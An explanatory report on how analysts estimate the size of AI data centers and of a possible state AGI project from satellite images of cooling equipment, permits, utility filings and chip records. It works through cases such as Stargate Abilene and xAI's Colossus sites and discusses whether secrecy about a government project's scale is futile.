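# Estimating the Scale of a Government AI Program from Its Power Use, Construction and Chip Supply

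## What outsiders try to measure, and why it matters for a state project

Outside analysts try to estimate how many specialized chips an AI program has, how much electricity the chips use and how much calculation they can perform. They study satellite images, building permits, utility filings and chip sales. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses such evidence to maintain a public database of large sites. Most of this work concerns private companies, but it is also relevant to governments, because a state that wanted to build advanced AI would need the same chips, buildings and power.

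A state AGI project is a government-run or government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as MeriTalk reported. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China.

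Such a project could take several forms. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considered the most extreme, in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. She noted that the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for defense purposes, might allow this without nationalizing any company, by letting the government take over the supply of computing that everyone else needs. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. In June 2026 President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both considering partial government ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Some government AI work is entirely public. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*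 (2026), the first-year cohort of the Genesis Mission, a program of AI for science, has 297 projects. A project could also be covert, with its sponsor hiding its existence or size from other states, the public or both.

### From chips to a trained model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a chip supply chain in which a few firms dominate design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the best-known designer. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

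Buyers then install the chips in data centers. A standard Nvidia rack stands a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A large site takes around two years and a few thousand workers to build. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, will cost about $32 billion.

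The electricity comes from the public grid through a substation, or from on-site generation, usually gas turbines. Many sites use both and keep diesel generators in reserve. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. A liquid coolant carries the heat from metal plates mounted on the chips to a loop of water, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it into the air. A site with more chips therefore needs more cooling equipment outdoors.

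Once the site works, the developer can use thousands of chips to train a single model for weeks or months. During training, the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it captures the patterns in the data. The finished model is a file, and running it to answer requests, which is called inference, occupies chips for as long as people use the model. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, developers also use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final training run.

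Outside estimates start from hardware because the early links of this chain are far easier to observe than the last one. Thousands of chips in one place need a large building and a lot of power, whereas anyone with access to a trained model can copy it onto other machines.

### Units of power and computation

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Ostrovsky puts it at about 10^26 for recent frontier models, those among the most capable. Compute capacity is the number of operations per second that the chips at one site, or all of one owner's chips, could perform at their peak. To estimate training compute from a site's capacity, analysts also need to know how long the training run lasted and how much of their peak speed the chips reached.

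Because AI chips vary in performance, analysts convert computing capacity into a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets this at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. A site's size in H100e is its total peak performance divided by that figure.

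Estimates of a site's power use must distinguish IT power, which the computing equipment alone draws, from facility power, which the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Both are usually given in megawatts (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the site's power reached the computing equipment.

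Operators normally report PUE as an average over a period such as a year, but cooling uses the most power on hot days, so the ratio at full load is usually higher. Epoch AI uses this peak PUE to estimate a site's size, with default values of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Capacity also differs from consumption, because the sites Epoch AI follows typically use 60 to 80 percent of the power they could draw.

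Suppose, then, that an analyst learns that a site has 100 MW of facility power, enough for roughly 100,000 American homes, and believes that it holds H100s. An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts. Its share of the server around it, with processors, memory and fans, multiplies that by 1.82, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Switches and other shared equipment add a further 14 percent, a factor that Epoch AI took from a reference design for a later Nvidia system. The calculation runs:

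- IT power = 100 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71 MW
- IT power per chip = 0.7 kW × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1.45 kW
- Number of chips = 71 MW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 49,000

Power Atlas, an engineering reference site, puts the IT power of a cluster of 1,024 H100s at 1.46 MW, or 1.43 kW per chip, which is close to the earlier figure. The result depends on the assumptions, however. With a PUE of 1.2, the same 100 MW would support about 57,000 chips.

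The type of chip matters more. Epoch AI estimated that Stargate Abilene, at one stage of construction, had 288 MW of facility power, 206 MW of IT power and 254,674 H100e. At that ratio, 100 MW of facility power would support about 88,000 H100e, well above the 49,000 in the example, because the site's chips are newer and do more computation per watt. As chips improve, power use also becomes a less reliable guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI found that the power demand of frontier training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year while their training compute grew four- to fivefold, because chips became more efficient and runs lasted longer.

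At their peak rate of about 9.7 × 10^19 operations per second, the 49,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. No real run sustains this peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A run's utilization is the share of peak performance it achieves, and the lower it is, the longer the run takes.

### Capacity, use and capability

Outsiders can use a chip count to estimate how much computing capacity exists, but not to tell who uses it and for what, or how capable the resulting AI is. People tend to confuse these three questions.

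Capacity is the most physical of the three, and outside evidence bears on it most directly. Use is harder to determine, because a data center that trains a new model can look identical from above to one that serves chatbot customers. A machine's location doesn't establish who uses it either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can reach many of these machines remotely through cloud services. The owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the user may be three different organizations, and the contracts between them are often secret. Not all AI capacity is used for work on the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimated that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

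A government that directed private companies, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's reading of the Defense Production Act, might never build a data center of its own. Its program would then use a share of the companies' data centers, and satellite images could help outsiders estimate the total capacity but not the government's share.

Proposals to measure use therefore rely on insiders. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload, and to publish how much of its computing goes to making models more capable. They consider the basic version too weak against a company determined to cheat, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. The AI company Anthropic has published figures on its own compute allocation and, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier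 labs*, promised to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

Capability is a step further from what outsiders can observe. Regulators have used training compute as a proxy for it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). According to Epoch AI, the proxy was reasonable when EU lawmakers drafted the act because pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, then took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. The proxy has since weakened because developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training and from data that other models generate, and the rules often don't count that compute.

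Developers hold the direct measures of their models' capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. He was responding to a similar release by OpenAI, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. A rival could know the size of every building a developer owns without knowing its models' pretraining loss.

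### A claim in two parts, and two audiences

Epoch AI's explainer on data centers calls the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because a data center program, with large-scale cooling equipment that is hard to miss, would be substantially harder to hide from the rest of the world.

Applied to governments, that observation becomes the claim that secrecy about the scale of a state AGI project (its chips, megawatts, money and computing capacity, as distinct from its methods and results) is largely futile, because outsiders will work the scale out anyway. It would follow that the government would lose little by officially disclosing it.

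Either half of this argument could be wrong on its own. Secrecy would be of some use if a government could hide a large part of its chips, or if outside estimates were too late or too imprecise for rivals to act on. Even where the estimates are good, an official figure could help a rival by giving it certainty where it had only a range, or by confirming which of several known sites belonged to the project.

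*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a similar argument about disclosing a project's capabilities and its safety case, the documented argument that its systems are safe. It contends that officials will exaggerate the downsides of openness, since China's leadership will probably learn what is going on through spying and hacking. The post also predicts that a developer could keep the existence of AGI secret for some months. This is compatible with Epoch AI's view that the buildings are hard to hide, because a project could conceal what its AI can do even if outsiders could estimate its computing capacity.

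Whether secrecy is futile also depends on whom it is meant to keep out. A government may want to hide a project from rival intelligence services, which have their own satellites, agents and hackers, or from its own public and legislature, which depend on the press, public records and what officials choose to tell them. The Manhattan Project's leaders tried to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. According to the AI Futures Project, they kept it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than American legislators did. If secrecy works only against a government's own public and legislature, protection from foreign rivals is a poor justification for it.

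Citizens have practical reasons to want to know how large a government AI program is. Epoch AI's cost model comes to $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power, a sum that a legislature would normally expect to debate. Data centers can also affect people who live nearby. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near an xAI data center after the company installed gas turbines. The effect on electricity bills is less clear. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale power prices across the mid-Atlantic and Midwest to data centers, but some industry observers blame faulty demand forecasts instead.

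Scale also matters for safety oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project report to its leadership whenever its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In AI companies' own safety frameworks, that factor ranges from two to six. Legislators who do not know how much hardware a project has will struggle to tell whether a report is overdue.

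The largest worry is the concentration of power. A writer in Lawfare argues that secretive, centralized AGI development would cause this and undermine public trust, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists greater concentration of power among the implications of merging Western efforts into one. Knowing a project's scale would show how much computing its leaders control, though not what they intend to do with it. The AI Futures Project asks for far more, including published scores for the best internal systems and access for thousands of outside researchers. Those measures would need the developer's cooperation, but outsiders can at least begin to check a figure in megawatts without it.

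## Satellite and aerial images: from cooling fans to megawatts

An outside estimate of a data center's power often starts with a satellite or aerial image. Before ordering one, analysts need to know the site's location, which they seldom find by scanning the map. Epoch AI gets leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. Its researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Once they knew the county, they searched images of it, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park.

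These searches all began with a tip. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, warns that finding even a very large data center from images alone may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. A covert project would give analysts fewer leads than a company that announces its plans.

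### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A data hall is a large, flat-roofed box, often pale to reflect sunlight, and from orbit it resembles a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's researchers distinguish data halls from these buildings by the equipment outside. Cooling units appear as rectangles with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls. Backup diesel generators are plainer rectangles, without fans, in rows beside the building. Data halls also have a substation nearby, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China, a building often covers the substation, but cables still come out of the building.

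No single feature shows conclusively whether a building is a data center. A substation next to a data hall may serve a different customer, and the power plant that feeds the hall may be miles away. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building is probably a warehouse if analysts can see only trucks and loading areas around its edges.

Cooling equipment is the best clue because ordinary buildings of the same size rarely have so much of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this clue becomes less useful as sites shrink. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW data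 center fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with inconspicuous air conditioning.

A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. His data center classifier detected every site above 10 MW in his sample and none below. Only four sites were below 10 MW, though, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The sites that train frontier models use hundreds of megawatts, far above the threshold.

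### Resolution, price and dates

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, which are enough to show when builders clear land and put up large structures. Analysts need pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify substations, generators and cooling equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The fans on a cooling tower are several feet or more across and stand out in high-resolution images. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are much smaller, so analysts need pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count them.

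Commercial providers such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "often prohibitively expensive". That may be true for a local campaign group, but not for a government. Google Earth offers sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date. Clouds can also hide a site for long periods in rainy regions.

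With a series of images, analysts can follow a building from cleared land through foundations, steel frame and roof to the installation of cooling equipment. The date the computers start work is harder to establish because it falls between images and leaves few signs outside. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) estimates this date for a site in Iowa from construction activity and parked cars. By the end of August 2024, the first building had all its generators and cooling towers, but construction continued and there were almost no parked cars. By February 2025, construction had stopped and there were many cars. Epoch AI chose a date in between, November 2024, and assumed that the second building would also need three months after its equipment was in place.

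Later images sometimes confirm such guesses. In January 2026, water vapor was rising from the cooling towers of four buildings at a Google site in Ohio, according to Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* (2026). Epoch AI had already counted all four as operational, the last since October. At a Meta site in Utah, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored smears on the cooling fans as evidence that two buildings were running. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade leaves a colored trace.

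Other guesses turn out wrong by months. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a list of corrections, records that an April 2026 post by Oracle implied that less of Stargate Abilene was running than the researchers had thought. They moved their estimates for one milestone from the start of April to late May, and for the opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

Images can also reveal delays that the builders deny. Data from SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images, suggested that about 40 percent of American AI data centers due in 2026 were at risk of finishing late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. The data also suggested that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies disputed this.

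### The cooling model

A site can't run more computing equipment than it can cool. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said his team first wants to know a site's power, because it can then work out the computing capacity and the cost. He said cooling is a useful clue when there is little other information.

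Analysts begin by deciding what kind of cooling equipment they are looking at. A cooling tower evaporates water to carry heat away, while an air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant. They then count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. Epoch AI has collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression to them, a formula that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from these visible features. Towers and chillers have separate formulas. Two further steps convert cooling into power:

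- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must remove along with the heat from the computers. The cooling capacity should therefore be between IT power and facility power, and the overhead between 1 and the peak PUE.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. From these dimensions the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document allows a check, since it gives the nominal capacity of the towers as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 4,396 watts:

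- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which is strong evidence that analysts can measure cooling capacity from above. However, the permit figure is the towers' rated capacity, not the heat they remove on a given day.

It is weaker evidence about the computers inside. With an overhead of 1.1, halfway between 1 and Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the remaining steps would run:

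- IT power = 210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW
- Facility power = 191 MW × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW

Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, less than half of what the formulas give when applied directly to the fan count. Spare cooling could explain part of the gap. Google's Council Bluffs buildings also have seven towers and 79 MW of IT power each, and Epoch AI judged that two of them were running close to full capacity when vapor was coming from only five towers on each. But five of the Omaha towers could remove about 150 MW of heat, so idle towers can't explain the whole gap.

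### How accurate the estimates are

The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how its operator runs it, and a still image doesn't show the fan speed. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's predictions were almost exactly right. In others it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

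Epoch AI initially found larger errors and then tuned the model using the reference data, so these comparisons are not an independent test. It is more cautious about the model's accuracy in general, and expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 200 MW, that range is about 143 to 280 MW. A rival government could use such an estimate to tell a 200 MW site from a gigawatt site, but not to tell whether a competitor was 20 percent ahead.

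The largest error on record came from mistaking air-cooled equipment for cooling towers. Epoch AI's researchers applied the cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers. Cooling towers and air-cooled units differ greatly in capacity. At Omaha, each tower fan accounts for about 15 MW of cooling. *xAI's Colossus 2*, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, counted 119 air-cooled chillers at a site in Memphis in August 2025 and put their combined capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW per chiller. The size of the building exposed the mistake at Fairwater, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

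Some buildings that can hold many AI chips have no obvious cooling fans outside, so they lack the most useful external sign of their power use. Amazon's standard data center, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's model does not cover this design, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

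Analysts can also measure a building correctly but be wrong about its purpose. Epoch AI had counted five of Meta's ordinary data centers and a tent-like structure as part of the Prometheus AI site until an industry expert familiar with the project corrected it in April 2026. Removing them cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million H100e to 1.0 million.

### Where images and announcements disagreed

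The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images against official statements at two sites. The first was in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where Khazna Data Centers announced in October 2024 that it was building a 100 MW data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The company said on October 15 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, since it already shows the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth.

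Khazna's next announcement matched the images less well. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the building's steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows large stretches of bare ground where the builders had yet to lay foundations, and later images suggest that the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. But the schedule also slipped. In October 2024 the company expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, and by April 2025 it was promising only an initial phase, for December 2026.

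The earliest image in the Ajman series was taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identifies the site as a future data center. The Federation of American Scientists could interpret the image because Khazna later disclosed what it was building.

At the second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the study examined power equipment. The local utility had labeled two substations on a satellite image in 2024, one with a capacity of 8 MW and the other with a planned 150 MW. A third substation was about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later announced a supply of that size. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity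 of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now puts the site's IT power at 340 MW.

At Colossus, the images contradicted the permits most clearly on gas turbines. Permits in 2024 covered 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as a clear violation. Finding the discrepancy required only counting turbines, which is much easier than estimating megawatts. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

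A similar dispute arose over xAI's next Memphis site, Colossus 2. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that it had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI's researchers could find only about 350 MW of cooling in a satellite image, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated 946 MW of IT power. Musk's figure was about right some months later, but in January it exaggerated the site's progress, just as Khazna's announcement had claimed more progress than its steelwork showed. A government with a covert project would want to understate its progress, and none of these cases tests how well images would reveal that.

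### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building holds, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation replies that analysts can't see a GPU from space but can still verify construction, identify equipment and make broad estimates of capacity.

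On power, the evidence since then mostly supports the reply. Heim and Pilz were writing about a year before Epoch AI released its data center database, and an estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is useful for many purposes. However, it only estimates how much power the site could use. Analysts can't read actual consumption from an image, although vapor and moving fans show that a building is running, and the number of active towers gives a rough idea of how hard.

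The objection is strongest on the type of chip. Epoch AI usually infers this from records of which company owns which chips, assuming that chips enter service about three months after sale. Each Omaha building has 79 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI credits the first, which opened in 2024, with about 40,000 H100e and the third, which opened in 2026, with about 111,000. It projects about 401,000 for a fifth building in 2028. The difference comes almost entirely from assumptions about newer chips. If a government acquired its chips secretly, analysts would have no ownership records, and they could be wrong about computing capacity by a factor of several even if they had the power exactly right.

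Any error in the estimated power or chip type carries over into the estimated number of chips. Images taken during construction might provide a separate check. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that, before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned. This would help only if a satellite passed over at the right time, and builders could cover the floor if they expected one.

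Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reached a conclusion close to Heim and Pilz's. They recommended that countries monitoring an AI agreement track chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". One reason was that developers are learning to spread a training run across several sites, which makes the size of any one building less informative.

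### Heat and closer views

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so they show the outside of a cooling unit but not whether it is hot. Thermal cameras detect the heat itself. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. This is far too coarse to count fans but fine enough to pick out groups of equipment. SatVu has published a thermal image of an American data center that it says shows which chillers and transformers are active. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images often reveal a site's start-up days or weeks before the owner announces it.

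If this holds up, it would address a weakness of ordinary images, which show when a roof was built more reliably than when operations began. However, the claims come from a company that sells the images, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the site in the company's published picture was a cryptocurrency mine. Mining chips and AI chips both turn electricity into heat, so a thermal image can show that a building is using a lot of power without showing what the power is used for.

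A data center that released its heat into the sea would also be hard to detect with thermal satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, whereas measuring sea surface temperature requires two longer wavelengths. The satellites that record those wavelengths have much coarser resolution. In 2006 researchers tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant generated about 5,900 MW and discharged its water at a single point on the surface. Heat from scattered units at depth would be much fainter by the time it reached the surface.

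Drones and airplanes can get closer than satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that they offer centimeter-scale detail and a slanted view, which can help analysts recognize equipment that is ambiguous from directly above. Epoch AI uses drone video and thermal images to identify types of cooling and power equipment and to determine when a site is running. Drone images contributed to its estimate for Colossus 2. In March 2026, SynMax used a thermal drone to check the opening date of a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Press releases had said the site would be online in late 2025, but SynMax's model suggested that this was too early (SynMax, *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, 2026).

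All of these flights took place where the law allowed them or nobody stopped them. A satellite can photograph a site without the country's permission, but a drone or an airplane has to enter the country's airspace, and the government can refuse. Aerial images are therefore least available for sites that a government is trying to hide, which is where analysts would most want them.

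## Permits, utility filings and electricity records

A company normally needs permission from several authorities before it can build a data center in the United States, and many of its applications become public. A government may be able to exempt its own projects. Analysts can use public applications to study a site without photographing it, and to learn about buildings and generators that don't exist yet. Epoch AI counts permits among its most useful sources, along with satellite images and company statements.

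### What each kind of document contains

Air-quality permits are usually the most helpful for estimating power. A data center's backup diesel generators pollute the air, so the operator normally needs a permit for them. Analysts can learn from the application how many generators the operator plans and the capacity of each. Gas turbines also require an air permit, whether they supply the site continuously or only in emergencies. The applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name.

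Local governments use building permits to check that a structure is safe and suits its location. They use water permits to limit how much a site takes from local supplies, which matters when cooling towers evaporate large amounts of water. No single document is likely to cover a complicated site. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI combined land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media.

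Tax agreements are another source, because a local government that offers a developer a tax break normally wants a written description of the project in return. Epoch AI used such an agreement to study Goodnight, a data center developed by Crusoe, which also developed Stargate Abilene.

Other records come from the electricity system. A developer that wants grid power has to request a connection, and planners then spend years studying which new transmission lines or larger transformers the grid would need, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Some grid operators also publish forecasts of future demand. In 2024 MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported announcements of new electricity demand, many of them for large data centers.

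A regulated utility that wants to build a power plant for a large new customer usually needs approval from a state utility commission, partly because other customers might have to share the cost. The case file can show how much demand the utility expects and when, but utilities often ask the commission to keep the customer's name and contract confidential.

Companies also publish some figures voluntarily. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs at Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI trusts estimates of IT power based on chip counts more than those based on cooling equipment, but it can seldom get chip counts.

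### From generators to megawatts

If an operator wants its whole site to keep running through a blackout, its backup generators must match the site's peak demand. Suppose a permit lists 60 diesel generators of 3 MW each. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, the calculation would run:

- Facility power = 60 × 3 MW = 180 MW
- IT power = 180 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 129 MW

The result is too high if some of the generators are spares, and too low if the operator backs up only part of the site, which Epoch AI says is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. One plausible reason is that a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, so the outage delays the developer's work but doesn't leave customers waiting.

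Treating generator capacity as site power would underestimate Stargate Abilene's power by about a factor of two. The site has a 10-turbine, 360 MW gas plant and 62 diesel generators, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). If each diesel generator had a capacity of 3 MW, the on-site total would be about 546 MW. But Epoch AI's cost estimate for the campus, $32 billion, corresponds to more than 1 GW of facility power at its typical $30 billion per gigawatt.

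The purpose of the generators can also be unclear. The Abilene permits allow the turbines to run continuously, but Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use them only for backup. If so, an analyst who added the turbines' capacity to that of the grid connection would count the same demand twice.

The emissions figures in a permit are a worse guide to power than the number and size of the machines, because they also depend on how many hours the operator plans to run them. Applicants also have a reason to keep these figures low, since higher ones can trigger stricter permitting. In Whitney, Texas, Cyrus One estimated that its generators would emit 249.1 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250-ton threshold. Near San Antonio, a Vantage data center got permission to emit 99.8 tons, where the threshold was 100. Floodlight examined 38 Texas data centers and found estimates just below such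 thresholds at more than half of them.

### Six estimates for one building

Because each source can mislead, Epoch AI compares several where it can. For Stargate Abilene, it compared six sources on power capacity, including direct reports and its own calculations from cooling equipment and chips. The results ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

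This was a judgment about which sources to believe, not an average. The chosen figure is only 6 percent above the lowest estimate but 23 percent below the highest. At the site's ratio of chips to power, the range corresponds to the following capacity per building:

| Facility power | Compute capacity |
|---|---|
| 139 MW (lowest) | about 123,000 H100e |
| 147 MW (chosen) | about 130,000 H100e |
| 190 MW (highest) | about 168,000 H100e |

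The highest estimate is 1.37 times the lowest, so the spread across six sources is close to the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects from a single estimate. Having several estimates mainly helps to catch large mistakes. For example, five other estimates for Microsoft's Fairwater building would have immediately exposed the cooling-tower mistake there.

The sources were less independent than they appear, since a developer's figures in different places may all come from the same internal plan. Stargate Abilene was also an easy case because its backers announced it as part of a $500 billion venture and its developer published a chip count. For a covert project, analysts would have to rely on cooling equipment, substations and whatever permits they could find.

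### On-site gas power

A data center that takes its electricity from the grid has to deal with a utility, a grid operator and sometimes a state commission. Developers can avoid all three by building their own power plants, which don't need approval from utilities or grid operators, according to Fortune (2026). But gas turbines pollute, so these developers still need air permits. For these sites, analysts have to look in environmental agencies' files for evidence they would otherwise seek in utility filings.

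In October 2026 the research group Better Data Center Project and the environmental law organization Earthjustice counted 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity for data centers. Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026) equates this to 23 percent of peak American electricity demand in 2025. According to Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026), the researchers combined the databases of several other trackers and checked them against permits, news reports and public disclosures.

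Most of this capacity is neither operating nor under construction. The market intelligence firm Cleanview found 4.9 GW of on-site gas power operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America, together about 12 percent of the 177 GW. Newsroom America also gives a smaller total for planned plants, a little over 115 GW as of the same month. The Better Data Center Project may include more because it counts dedicated power supplies in general. With either total, an analyst who used planned turbines to estimate future AI capacity would probably overestimate it. According to Fortune, developers will probably not build all of the proposed plants, and some will run theirs only until a grid connection arrives.

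An air permit may also name a power company rather than the data center's owner. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* describes how Cleanview linked a planned 7.5 GW gas plant in Texas to Amazon. The plant received air permits in January 2026. In early August Amazon received construction permits, and satellite images showed that clearing had begun at the site listed in the plant's air permit records. Cleanview then asked Amazon, which confirmed the link, as a government agency with a covert project would not have done. The plant could supply about 50 buildings the size of those at Abilene, and the documents made its size public months before analysts linked it to a user.

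Developers often choose sites where permits are easier to get. Four gas projects lie just outside the Dallas-Fort Worth area where ozone pollution triggers stricter permitting, within five miles of its boundary. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, xAI put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been for faster approval. A search of only Tennessee's records would have missed them. Air permit records also omit turbines that operators run without a permit, as xAI did at its first Memphis site.

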